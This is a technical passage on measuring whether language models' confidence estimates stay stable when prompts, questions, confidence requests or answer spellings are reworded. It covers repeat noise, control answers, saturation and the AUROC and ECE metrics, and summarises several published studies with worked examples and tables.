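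Missing numbers should not count as agreement. If a model refuses under four of five wordings, the one remaining number has a standard deviation of zero, which would be scored as perfect agreement. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), a study of models' answers to questions about values, avoids this by marking the variation between repeats as undefined when there are fewer than two valid responses.

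### Repeating the identical prompt

Models often give different numbers for the same prompt. A tester who doesn't check for this will mistake that noise for an effect of wording. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) uses terms from psychological testing for the two kinds of variation. "Test-retest" reliability is agreement between runs of the same prompt, and "parallel-forms" reliability is agreement between differently worded prompts with the same meaning.

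Repeats are still needed at temperature 0, because small rounding differences in the computation or an unannounced update to the model can change the output. In their study of rewording and confidence, Xia and colleagues report an example from GPT-4o with greedy decoding. Two of the sampled answers to a biology question were identical ("Fallopian tube."), but GPT-4o gave one 90% confidence and the other 100%.

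The noise between repeated runs of the same prompt can be as large as the effect of wording. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probabilities of medical diagnoses. When they repeated a prompt, the stated probabilities had an average standard deviation of 0.0965. When they changed the prompt, the root-mean-square difference between the probabilities was 0.1228. Two single responses to the same prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.0965, would have a root-mean-square difference of about 0.136 (√2 × 0.0965). So if each comparison was between single responses, noise alone could account for the whole difference.

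To remove the noise from a result, a tester subtracts variances, which are squared standard deviations. *Hidden Measurement Error* gives the reason: when two sources of variation are independent, their variances add up. If the tester averages K repeats of each wording, the noise variance falls by a factor of K, the same rule that *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) applies to benchmark scores:

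observed variance = wording variance + noise variance / K

The repeats and the rewordings must use the same settings if a tester is to subtract sampling noise from the wording effect. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* measured noise with ten random seeds but tested its 30 prompt variants at temperature 0. This separates the two sources of variation, but a tester couldn't subtract one from the other because the second measurement excluded most of the sampling noise. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so they describe their estimate of the wording effect as an upper bound.

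Repeating every wording gives the best estimate of the noise but takes the most requests. Repeating only the original wording takes fewer, but requires assuming that the other wordings are equally noisy. With 200 questions, five wordings and one fixed answer, the basic test takes 1,000 requests. Running each original question ten more times adds 2,000, while running every wording ten times brings the total to 10,000.

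### Adding different answers as a control

A model that always states 95% confidence passes any test of stability, so the tester also needs a case in which confidence should change. The simplest is a different answer to the same question. If a model gives 90% to the claim that the Suez Canal opened in 1869, it should give no more than 10% to the claim that the canal opened in 1859.

The alternative answers can come from the tester or from the model. A tester can choose a plausible wrong answer for every question, including those the model always answers the same way, but an absurd choice makes the control too easy. Answers sampled from the model are plausible for that model, but they are available only for questions it answers inconsistently. On those questions, a small gap may be correct. A model that is equally uncertain between 1869 and 1859 should give both about the same confidence,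 with neither above 50%.

### A worked example

Suppose the tester fixes two answers to the Suez Canal question and asks for the model's confidence in each under five wordings:

| Wording | Confidence in 1869 | Confidence in 1859 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.84 | 0.12 |

The squared distances of the five "1869" values from their average add up to 0.077. Dividing by five gives a variance of 0.0154, and the square root is a standard deviation of 0.124. The stability score is 1 minus the standard deviation:

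stability score = 1 − 0.124 = 0.876

If ten repeats of the first wording have a standard deviation of 0.05, the part left for wording is

√(0.124² − 0.05²) ≈ 0.114

So most of the spread comes from the wording. Dividing by five gives the population standard deviation, which describes these five wordings. Dividing by four instead estimates the spread over all possible neutral rewordings, which is 0.139 before subtracting the noise and about 0.129 after.

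The example's score of 0.876 is only about halfway between the score for random numbers and the score for perfect stability. In the first version of their paper, Xia and colleagues included a baseline that output random numbers, and it scored 0.728. Values split evenly between 0 and 1 are as unstable as possible and still score 0.5.

The score also doesn't reveal that nearly all the variation comes from wording 3. The other four values average 0.90, and wording 3 is six noise standard deviations below that. Without it, the standard deviation is 0.035, less than the noise floor. The tester should repeat wording 3 to confirm the drop, then reread it for an ambiguity that the equivalence check missed.

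For someone acting on these numbers, the most useful result may be how often the wording changes the decision. If answers with confidence below 0.8 go to a human checker, one of the five wordings would send this answer there. The decision can vary with the wording even when the stability score is high. Confidence values of 0.79, 0.81, 0.79, 0.81 and 0.80 have a stability score of 0.991, yet two of the five fall below the threshold.

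The last column of the table is the control. The averages for the two dates are 0.72 apart, about six times the standard deviation across wordings. This model's confidence depends much more on the answer than on the phrasing, which is the desired result. However, a 30-point drop under one wording is still a failure on that question.

### The scores of Xia and colleagues

Xia and colleagues use three scores for the same purposes, each averaged over questions. They use "stability" in a narrower sense than in the example above, so each score is named here for what varies.

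- **Prompt robustness** = 1 − the standard deviation of confidence in one answer across different prompts. This is the stability score from the worked example.
- **Answer stability** = 1 − the standard deviation of confidence across answers with the same meaning, such as "Ovary" and "The ovary". To get these, the researchers sample ten answers, group them by meaning and take the largest group.
- **Answer sensitivity** = the absolute gap between confidence in the most common answer and confidence in the least common one, in the simple case where each meaning has a single confidence value.

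*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* also treats rewording the prompt and rewording the answer as separate tests. It points out that a method can pass the answer test by construction. Sampled confidence gets a perfect score on that test because it counts answers with the same meaning together, so the score isn't evidence of anything.

One question in the study asked what the oocyte (egg cell) leaves shortly before fertilisation, and the reference answer was the ovary. GPT-4o answered "ovary" eight times and "Fallopian tube" twice. P(True) was 1.00 for every "ovary" and 0.00 for "Fallopian tube", so its sensitivity was 1.00, the maximum. Stated confidence was 0.90 for every "ovary" and averaged 0.95 for "Fallopian tube". Its sensitivity was 0.05 even though it was higher for the wrong answer, because the score measures how much confidence changes between answers, regardless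 of direction.

The other question was "What genre is Amen?" Mistral Large, a model with 123 billion parameters, never gave the reference answer, situation comedy. It answered R&B, gospel, drama, rap rock and reggae, and stated 95% confidence in each except rap rock, which got 85%. R&B and gospel could both be right, but no sensible set of beliefs about one title would add up to 465%. Yet stated confidence had an answer stability of 1.00 on this question, because the model stated 95% every time it answered "R&B".

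The main experiment covered ten ways of estimating confidence, eleven models and four sets of factual questions (Natural Questions, SciQ, TriviaQA and PopQA). All the models except GPT-4o have openly available weights. The researchers worded the instruction in ten ways, such as "Answer the question with minimal words" and "Provide an answer for the question without explanation". They used greedy decoding to measure prompt robustness, and they used GPT-4o to judge which answers meant the same thing.

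The table gives the averages on PopQA for the instruction-tuned models, leaving out two reasoning models that behaved similarly. GPT-4o is missing for the methods that need more access than its provider allows.

| Method | Prompt robustness | Answer stability | Answer sensitivity | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Token-level confidence | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
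| Token-level confidence, rescaled to fit accuracy (Platt scaling) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| Boosted probability (a variant of token-level confidence) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| P(True) | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Separate model that reads the question and answer (Calib1) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Classifier on the model's internal state after the answer (SAPLMA) | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
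| Classifier on the model's internal state after the question, P(IK) | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| Statistic of internal states | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| Statistic of attention weights | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.05 |

Every method scored at least 0.92 on robustness and 0.99 on answer stability. The methods differed more in sensitivity, where only token-level confidence and P(True) exceeded 0.2. Across all the models, stated confidence scored 0.99 on robustness and 0.03 on sensitivity for SciQ, and 0.98 and 0.07 for PopQA. In the first version of the paper, stated confidence had an average sensitivity of 0.065, compared with 0.091 for random numbers.

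The P(IK) row shows a real method that behaves like the simulated estimator that ignored the answer and still scored well. P(IK) is computed from the model's internal state before it writes an answer, so it can only predict whether the model will get the question right. On PopQA, P(IK) had an ECE of 0.08 and an AUROC of 0.82, but its sensitivity was exactly zero.

The researchers never reworded the questions themselves, so we can learn less about the rewording test from these results than the robustness column suggests. They kept the questions fixed to avoid introducing ambiguity, and explain that bolder changes that preserve the meaning are hard to find across whole datasets. A robustness of 0.98 therefore means that a model's stated confidence hardly changed when "Answer the question" became "Provide an answer". It doesn't show how the model would respond to a differently phrased question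 about the Suez Canal.

Rewording the request for confidence changed stated confidence more than rewording the request for an answer did, with robustness scores of 0.913 and 0.986 respectively. In one case, GPT-4o correctly named the frog in the children's series *Hector's House* as Kiki. Seven versions of the confidence request gave 0.90, 0.90, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.05 and 0.95, for a robustness of 0.72, about what random numbers would get. Wording alone doesn't account for all of this variation, because some versions changed the scale or asked for a phrase from a list. The highest phrase on the list counted as 0.95, so even a perfectly consistent model couldn't have used it to match an earlier 100%.

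That difference also helps explain why the paper's conclusion changed. The first version's abstract was harsher about robustness. According to the revised abstract, most methods are highly robust and stable but weak at telling different answers apart. In the first version's main results, the researchers tested stated confidence by varying the confidence request, and it averaged 0.904, ranging from 0.751 for OLMo-2 7B to 0.949 for Qwen2.5 72B. The revised main results vary the request for an answer instead. That is a fairer comparison between methods but an easier test for stated confidence, which the model gives in a separate second step.

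### Saturation

Saturation occurs when confidence scores crowd at one end of the scale, usually near 100%. Rewording barely changes saturated scores because they vary little under any conditions.

Stated confidence on PopQA looks saturated. A model that always stated 95% and got 36% of the answers right would have an ECE of 0.59 and a Brier score of about 0.58. The measured averages were 0.59 and 0.56, so the models did about as well on these two scores as one that always states the same confidence.

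Cacioli observed saturation in seven open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. On average, they stated at least 95% confidence in 91.7% of their answers, and two of them never stated less than 50% on more than 500 questions. The AUROCs were still between 0.53 and 0.68, because the few answers with lower confidence were somewhat more likely to be wrong. The models as a group also still tended to state lower confidence on harder questions (a correlation of 0.50 between difficulty and average confidence).

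Larger commercial models also use few confidence values. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most frequent numbers made up 78% to 92% of its responses, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100% confidence on 68.4% of questions and got 79% of those right. Still, the models' AUROCs were between 0.74 and 0.88, well above those of Cacioli's small models, so confidence stated in a few round numbers can still help separate right answers from wrong ones.

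Before computing a stability score, a tester should therefore check how the confidence values are distributed. Cacioli rejects a set of values if it contains fewer than three distinct ones or if more than 95% of them fall on the same side of 50%. The second rule is too strict for easy questions. A model whose confidence ranges from 55% to 99% would fail it, even if its confidence is usefully lower where it makes more mistakes. It's safer to report the number of distinct values, the share of answers given the most common value and the share given 95% or above, and to add harder questions if the values are bunched together.

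A different response scale may help a little. Dai and Wang found that all the models they tested had higher metacognitive efficiency with a scale from 0 to 20 than with one from 0 to 100. An efficiency of 1 means that confidence captures all the available information about which answers are right. Efficiency rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 didn't spread the scores out, because the models still gave scores near the top.

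A tester with access to token probabilities can use the probabilities of the digits as well as the digits the model writes. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026), this increased the number of distinct confidence values from at most 12 to at least 630. Finer values make small shifts visible, but they can't make an uninformative signal informative.

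### Reading the scores together

Rescaling can also improve a stability score without making the confidence any more trustworthy, as the PopQA table shows. Platt scaling passes token-level confidence through a fixed curve that keeps the values in the same order, so AUROC stays at 0.83. The curve adds no information, but it squeezes the values closer together, so robustness rises from 0.95 to 0.99 and sensitivity falls from 0.21 to 0.04.

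Dividing the movement caused by wording by the movement caused by different answers largely cancels this effect. The ratio is 0.05 / 0.21 before scaling and 0.01 / 0.04 after, or about a quarter both times. For stated confidence it is 0.02 / 0.08, also about a quarter. These ratios are rough because they come from rounded averages, but they suggest that stated confidence wasn't really steadier than token-level confidence in that experiment and only moved less in response to both wording and different answers.

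Agreement between stated and token-level confidence can mislead for the same reason. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the two may be close because both mostly fall in a narrow range, while neither ranks the answers usefully. It advises against using stated confidence for fine distinctions when the scores cluster near the top or have a low standard deviation.

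A low AUROC doesn't by itself show that a model misreports its uncertainty, since the model may be honestly reporting mistaken beliefs. The table lists the most likely explanation for each combination of scores.

| Stability | Sensitivity | AUROC | Spread of scores | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Near zero | Near 0.5 | A few values near the top | Saturation; the model hasn't passed a meaningful test |
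| High | Near zero | Well above 0.5 | Wide | Confidence follows the difficulty of the question and ignores the answer |
| High | High | Near 0.5 | Wide | Confidence depends on the answer but doesn't predict accuracy; the model may be reporting false beliefs |
| Low | High | Well above 0.5 | Wide | Confidence is informative but depends on wording; averaging over several rewordings may help |
| High | High | Well above 0.5 | Wide | A genuine pass on these questions and rewordings |

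## How stated and token-level confidence behave under rewording

In direct comparisons of confidence measures, stated confidence usually changes least with the wording. Often, though, this is only because the model states nearly the same number for every answer. The results also depend on what the tester rewords. Stated confidence may hardly change under a new instruction but jump when the tester spells the answer differently.

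### Rewording the instruction

Kim and Kang tested token-level confidence in five open chat models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B) on four sets of factual questions. Each model answered each question once, under a prompt that asked for a short guess and the probability that it was right. Asked when the Suez Canal opened, for example, a model might write "1869" and "0.9". Kim and Kang then measured the answer's token probabilities, changing only the text in front of the answer and keeping the answer, the stated number and the right-or-wrong label fixed. In one version, the text was just the question and "Answer:". In another, it was the full prompt that had produced the answer.

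| Text before the answer | Average token-level confidence | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 0.149 | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Original prompt | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.308 |

The two calibration errors are almost equal, but they come from opposite faults. Average token-level confidence was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set after the bare question, and above accuracy in all 20 after the original prompt. The rise in AUROC is more surprising, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. The new text changed which answers had the highest confidence, as well as raising confidence overall.

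Changing the prompt also changed which confidence measure looked better. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 throughout, which was higher than that of token-level confidence after the bare question but lower than that of token-level confidence after the original prompt. The better measure switched in 8 of the 20 combinations on AUROC and in 8 on ECE, counting only differences outside the margin of error. Larger models showed the effect too. The average shift in AUROC was 0.288 for Qwen2.5 72B, compared with 0.189 for the five main models.

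Only a small part of this shift counts as a failure of the rewording test, because the original prompt also asked for a guess "as short as possible". After a bare question, a chat model may be about to write "The Suez Canal opened in 1869", in which case it would give a low probability to starting with "1869", however sure it is of the year. Kim and Kang's breakdown of the prompt fits this explanation. Each row of the next table adds to the text in the row above, and the label before the answer is always "Guess:".

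| Text before the answer | Average token-level confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.229 | 0.611 |
| Plus an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.582 | 0.719 |
| Plus the rest of the answer template | 0.663 | 0.759 |
| Plus the request for a probability | 0.732 | 0.757 |

The instruction to give a short guess made the biggest difference, although the effect of each addition to the prompt depends on the order in which the researchers added them. Asking for a probability raised confidence by seven points without improving the ranking. Replacing the label "Answer:" with "Guess:" while keeping the short-guess instruction was the change closest to a neutral rewording, and it moved average confidence from 0.562 to 0.582 and AUROC from 0.722 to 0.719. These are averages, so larger shifts on individual questions may have cancelled out.

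On multiple-choice questions, both prompts asked for a single letter. The shift in ECE there was at most 0.057 for four of the models. For Qwen3.5-9B it was still 0.148 on one question set and 0.343 on the other, so the form of the answer can't fully explain the shift.

A model's answer also gets a higher score under the prompt that produced it. Kim and Kang collected a second set of answers with the short-guess instruction alone, and the two sets differed on about 60% of questions. Where they differed, the answer from the original prompt scored 0.318 higher than the other answer under that prompt and 0.121 lower under the short-guess instruction. This is expected, because greedy decoding picks likely tokens. But it can mislead a tester who lets the answer vary, because the model may look confident both times even if one wording leads to "1869" and another to "1859".

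The practical risk in acting on token-level confidence is using a threshold that was set under a different prompt. The researchers fitted a correction that made the scores match accuracy under one prompt, then applied it under the other. On average, the Brier score was 0.05 to 0.15 worse than with a correction fitted to the prompt in use, depending on the type of correction and which prompt it came from.

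Their checklist for anyone comparing stated with token-level confidence asks for:

- the prompt and decoding settings that produced the answer
- confirmation that the token-level score and the right-or-wrong label both refer to the model's own answer
- the full prompt under which the token probabilities were read, including the chat template, and the place where the answer starts
- the method of combining token probabilities
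- the rule for marking answers right, and the answer format
- a ranking measure such as AUROC alongside ECE
- the method of calculating ECE, with its groups
- uncertainty intervals for the difference between the two readings, naming a better one only where the intervals exclude zero
- the source and exact spelling of any answer that the tester supplied

Some of these details matter much more than others. Marking answers by exact match instead of a looser rule changed the ECE comparison by 0.181 after the bare question, but by only 0.005 after the original prompt. Calculating ECE another way never changed it by more than 0.027 on average. Leaving out the prompt is the most serious omission, and it is fairly common. Kim and Kang found that 4 of 15 methods in 12 published comparisons lacked a clear statement of the prompt, the position of the answer, or both.

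### Rewording the question

Unlike that experiment, *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* reworded the question itself, using sentence patterns that Elazar and colleagues collected for expressing one fact in several ways. Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open reasoning model, answered each wording 16 times. Sampled confidence differed by an average of 0.163 between two wordings of a fact, while stated confidence differed by only 0.025. P(True) was also nearly constant.

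Stated confidence and P(True), the two steadier measures, were much less informative than sampled confidence. On a separate set of hard factual questions, their AUROCs were 0.559 and 0.596, compared with 0.825 for sampled confidence. The model's stated confidences in its different answers to the same question should have added up to 1, but they missed that total by about 5 on average, as they would if the model gave six incompatible answers and was certain of each.

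Sampled confidence would have moved somewhat even if wording had no effect, because 16 answers give only a rough estimate. If a model gives an answer with probability p, that answer's share of 16 samples has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/16), which is 0.125 when p is one half. The difference between two such shares has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or 0.177, and its average size is about 0.8 times that, or 0.14.

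| True share of the answer | Average gap between two sets of 16 samples, by chance |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 90% | 0.08 |
| 80% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.14 |

Chance could produce most of the 0.163 if the model were evenly split on every question, and about half of it if agreement were usually near 90%. Subtracting the chance variance from the total variance leaves a wording effect of roughly 0.08 in the first case and 0.14 in the second. The researchers could have measured the chance variation by running one wording twice, but they report no such comparison.

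Another result is good evidence that wording has some effect beyond chance. Across six models, the spread between wordings grew from 0.438 with 4 samples to 0.508 with up to 16. If the spread were only noise, it should have shrunk. For a model that gives each of two answers half the time, the gap expected by chance between two wordings falls from 0.27 with 4 samples to 0.14 with 16.

The growth in spread may come simply from taking more samples. The paper defines confidence in a question as confidence in the model's top answer. With 4 samples, the top answer's share can't fall below 1/4, even if all four answers differ, but with 16 it can fall to 1/16. If one wording always gets the same answer and another never gets the same answer twice, going from 4 samples to 16 raises the measured spread from 0.75 to 0.94. The definition also means that the confidences compared across wordings may be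 for different answers, so a model that switched from one answer to another with equal confidence would appear stable.

The near-constant stated confidence turns out to be peculiar to the one Qwen model. The paper's appendix has results for nine others, with about six wordings per fact:

| Model | Range of sampled confidence across wordings | Range of stated confidence across wordings |
|---|---|---|
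| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 0.252 | 0.207 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 0.280 | 0.545 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 0.498 | 0.314 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 0.625 | 0.642 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.677 | 0.123 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.541 | 0.170 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.584 | 0.287 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.522 | 0.363 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled, 32B | 0.323 | 0.311 |

A range across six wordings is naturally about twice as wide as the gap between two, but that is far from enough to explain a range of 0.642. For LLaMA 3.2 3B, stated confidence had an average standard deviation of 0.257 across wordings, which gives a stability score of 0.743, barely above the 0.728 that Xia and colleagues got from random numbers. Stated confidence still varied less than sampled confidence in seven of the nine models.

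These figures should be read with caution. The models answered each wording afresh, so some of the movement in confidence reflects a change of answer. It's also unclear how many facts the test covered. The main text gives 1,500 with two wordings each, while the appendix gives 35 facts and 214 prompts. If it covered only 35, a few unusual facts could noticeably shift a model's average.

The paper also contradicts itself on model size. It describes smaller models as more sensitive to wording in its results section, but says in its discussion that sensitivity grows with size in the LLaMA family. The appendix supports the second claim for LLaMA's sampled confidence, whose range rises steadily with model size from 0.252 to 0.625. However, the range for sampled confidence falls from the smaller Gemma model to the larger one, and the range for LLaMA's stated confidence goes up and down as size increases.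 Testers shouldn't assume that a larger model will be either more or less sensitive to wording.

Better calibration does not guarantee that confidence stays steady across wordings. When the researchers told LLaMA 3 8B to think step by step, the calibration error of its sampled confidence fell from 0.271 to 0.212, but the range across wordings hardly changed (0.498 to 0.488).

*Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024) helps explain how a method can look robust on average and still be erratic on single facts. A model wrote about eight paraphrases of each of a set of true and false statements, such as "Victor Hugo was born in France", and a second model checked that each paraphrase and its original implied each other. Eight open models from the Falcon and Mistral families then rated the statements by several methods. Each method separated true from false statements about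 equally well across ten sets of paraphrases.

The scores for individual facts were less steady. Many barely moved across paraphrases, but others had a standard deviation of up to 0.5, and a few reached 0.7. Mahaut and colleagues measured this with a trained probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state. The probe was their most accurate method, but it doesn't measure how much the models' stated confidence would have changed. The researchers also translated the statements into French and Polish. For models with at least 40 billion parameters, the probe's scores in any two languages had a correlation above 0.7. The ranking of facts stayed largely the same across languages, though the differences in the scores were too large to be chance.

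Token-level confidence can also shift under paraphrase without a detectable change in accuracy. In *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025), seven open models classified sentences from medical abstracts, along with five GPT-4o-mini paraphrases of each, as stating a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship. Accuracy on the paraphrases was statistically indistinguishable from accuracy on the originals. But for the three Pythia and two Dolly models, the entropy of the probabilities over the options, a measure of how evenly they are spread, differed significantly between originals and paraphrases.

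With more than 18,000 sentences, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so it is more useful to measure how far the probabilities move between paraphrases. The researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Moving from 95% and 5% on a two-way choice to 65% and 35%, for example, gives a divergence of 0.26. The divergence stayed below 0.15 for the models without instruction tuning. It was above 0.5 for the Qwen model, which the paper classes as instruction-tuned, and above 1.0 for the instruction-tuned Dolly models.

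The untuned models were steady only because they gave the four options nearly equal probabilities every time, and their accuracy was close to chance. This resembles saturation, except that the scores cluster near equal probabilities instead of near certainty. The higher figures don't isolate the effect of wording either. Changing "may reduce" to "reduces" would change the correct label from a conditional to a direct cause, and the researchers shuffled the options for each question, which could also change the probabilities.

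### How much accuracy changes

Confidence may also change because a model is better at one version of a question than another. *Measured or Real?* (2026) reports a test of 15 models on 2,365 easy science questions, under 32 combinations of wording, option order and number of worked examples. Under a single combination, the reliability of question difficulty was at most 0.65, and at most 0.62 on three other benchmarks, where 1 would mean that the same questions were hard for a model every time. Averaging over all 32 combinations raised reliability to at least 0.91 wherever it started at 0.2 or more. A tester who wants to know which questions are hard for a model should therefore average over several prompts.

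The strongest current models still make scattered mistakes on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts arranged in families of four related versions. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related versions, they averaged 85.8%, and the best of them scored 92.4%.

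Rewording may not have caused that fall. With a 97% chance of success on each try, four independent tries would all succeed only 0.97⁴ = 89% of the time, and more tries would lower the figure further. The versions can also change the objects or the layout as well as the wording, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. In addition, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which a text-only test of confidence wouldn't involve. The exam measured correctness, not confidence, so it can't show whether these models' stated confidence is stable. It does show that testers can't count on even the best models to answer consistently, which is a good reason to hold the answer constant when comparing confidence.

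### Rewording the request for confidence

In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) kept the question and answer the same and reworded only the request for confidence. They tested two recent commercial models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, on 99 trivia questions. After a model had answered, they asked it for the probability that the answer was true. They then asked again, once for the probability of being correct on a scale from 0 to 100 and once for the probability of being incorrect, which they subtracted from 1.

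| Model | New request | Average change | Answers that moved by 0.2 or more | Answers that crossed 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Probability of being correct | 0.084 | 9 of 99 | 9 of 99 |
| DeepSeek Flash | Probability of being incorrect | 0.043 | 4 of 99 | 4 of 99 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Probability of being correct | 0.053 | 6 of 99 | 4 of 99 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Probability of being incorrect | 0.066 | 7 of 99 | 6 of 99 |

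If the threshold for human checking were a stated confidence of 0.8, changing the wording of the request for confidence would change whether 4% to 9% of answers were checked. Asking for the probability of being incorrect shifted DeepSeek Flash's stated confidence half as much as the other new request did, but shifted Claude Sonnet 5's slightly more than the other request did.

The sample is too small for precise estimates. With 4 of 99 answers, the true rate could plausibly be 2% to 10%, and with 9 of 99 it could be 5% to 16%. One model made only nine errors and the other eight, so the changes in AUROC between requests (the largest was from 0.959 to 0.909, for Claude Sonnet 5) depend on very few wrong answers.

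Meyer and colleagues also don't report how much the numbers changed when they repeated one request exactly. Claude Sonnet 5 ran at its provider's default temperature, because the service didn't let them set one, so some of the change in its numbers may be sampling noise. Noise as large as Yamin and colleagues found when they repeated medical prompts would produce an average change of about 0.11 between two responses, more than any average change in the table. The task and models were different, so this doesn't prove that the effect is noise, but noise remains a possible explanation.

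The point in the conversation at which a model is asked for its confidence can also affect calibration. When DeepSeek Flash gave its confidence along with its answer, its ECE was 0.029. When it judged the same answers afterwards, its confidence averaged 0.776 even though 90.9% of the answers were right, and its ECE rose to 0.133. Claude Sonnet 5's ECE rose much less, from 0.048 to 0.075.

Karmakar and Chatterjee reworded the request on a larger scale, with 500 questions for each combination of model, question set and prompt. They asked for confidence either as a decimal between 0 and 1 or as a percentage in reply to "How confident are you in your answer?" On MMLU-Pro, the hard ten-option exam, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy changed by less than three percentage points for Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B. It rose from 61 to 70 points for Phi-4-mini and fell from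 60 to 32 for Llama-3.2-3B, but the 32-point figure comes from a single version of the exam prompt, because the others produced too few readable numbers.

These averages are compatible with the movement in the smaller study. If confidence rose by eight points for half the answers and fell by eight for the other half, the average wouldn't change. So a claim that a model is generally overconfident can still hold when the request changes, even if the model's confidence in a particular answer shifts.

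The wording of the request also affected how often the model gave a readable number. Under one version of the exam prompt, 21% of Mistral-7B's responses to a set of science questions contained a readable number when the prompt asked for a decimal, compared with 78% when it asked for a percentage.

### Respelling the answer

A model's stated confidence can change when only the wording of the answer changes, which should be the easiest rewording to ignore. Kim and Kang tested this by putting an answer into the model's reply and letting the model write only the probability. When they replaced one accepted name for the answer with the question set's standard form, confidence rose by an average of 0.114. On questions where the two forms really differed, it rose by 0.152. The average rise ranged from 0.030 for Llama-3-8B to 0.225 for Qwen3.5-9B.

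The models' confidence depended more on which accepted name an answer used than on whether the answer was correct. On the same trivia questions, they gave the standard form of the right answer only 0.074 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer generated by another model. When the right answer appeared under its other accepted name, they gave it 0.019 less confidence than the wrong answer. Their confidence was low for absurd answers, averaging 0.183 for answers taken from unrelated questions, but it did not reliably separate right answers from plausible wrong ones.

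Part of the spelling effect may be reasonable doubt, since an unusual name can be harder to recognise or might refer to someone else. The standard form also matched the models' own correct answer in 77% of cases, compared with 18% for the other name. A tester who supplies answers should therefore use the same spelling under every wording of the question, ideally the one the model chose itself. Giving a model its own answer left 97% of its stated numbers unchanged.

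### Which reading is steadier

The table below shows how each reading moved under rewording. The rows come from different models and use different measures, so they are a better guide to the pattern than to the exact sizes of the changes. The first row uses the standard deviations that Xia and colleagues found when they reworded a short instruction.

| What changes | Stated confidence | Token-level confidence | Sampled confidence |
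|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction, same form of answer | About 0.02 | About 0.05 | No figure |
| Instruction, different form of answer | No figure | Average rose from 0.15 to 0.73 | No figure |
| Question | 0.03 for one saturated model; ranges of 0.12 to 0.64 for nine others | Large shifts in instruction-tuned models | 0.16 for the same model, partly noise; ranges of 0.25 to 0.68 for the others |
| Request for confidence | 0.04 to 0.08, possibly noise | Average rose by 0.07 when the prompt included a request | No effect, because there is no request |
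| Spelling of the answer | 0.11 | Changes, because it measures the spelling | No effect, because it groups answers by meaning |

Stated confidence is the steadiest measure when the instruction changes, and usually when the question does. But it can shift with the wording of the request for confidence and the spelling of a supplied answer. Sampled confidence is unaffected by either but shifts most when the question changes. Token-level confidence is steady only while the expected form of the answer stays the same, so it is safest to use on multiple-choice questions.

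A confidence measure that stays steady under rewording is often less informative about which answers are wrong, especially on hard questions. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's study, stated confidence on MMLU-Pro averaged 25 to 60 points above token-level confidence in the same answers. Llama-3.2-3B's token probabilities reflected its low chance of being right much more closely than its stated confidence did, with an expected calibration error of 0.085 compared with 0.625.

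Token-level confidence must be defined carefully to be useful. A tester can use either the raw probability of the chosen answer letter or that letter's share of the total probability given to all the valid letters. Across 125 combinations of model, question set and prompt, this choice alone changed expected calibration error (ECE) by an average of 0.149.

Stated confidence can be informative. In tests by Meyer and colleagues, the confidence a model stated with its answer had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three further samples. The result for Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking was the reverse, with sampled confidence far better. Three samples allow only four possible scores, and the trivia questions were easy enough for the models to get more than 90% right. All three extra samples also repeated the wrong answer in four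 of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight.

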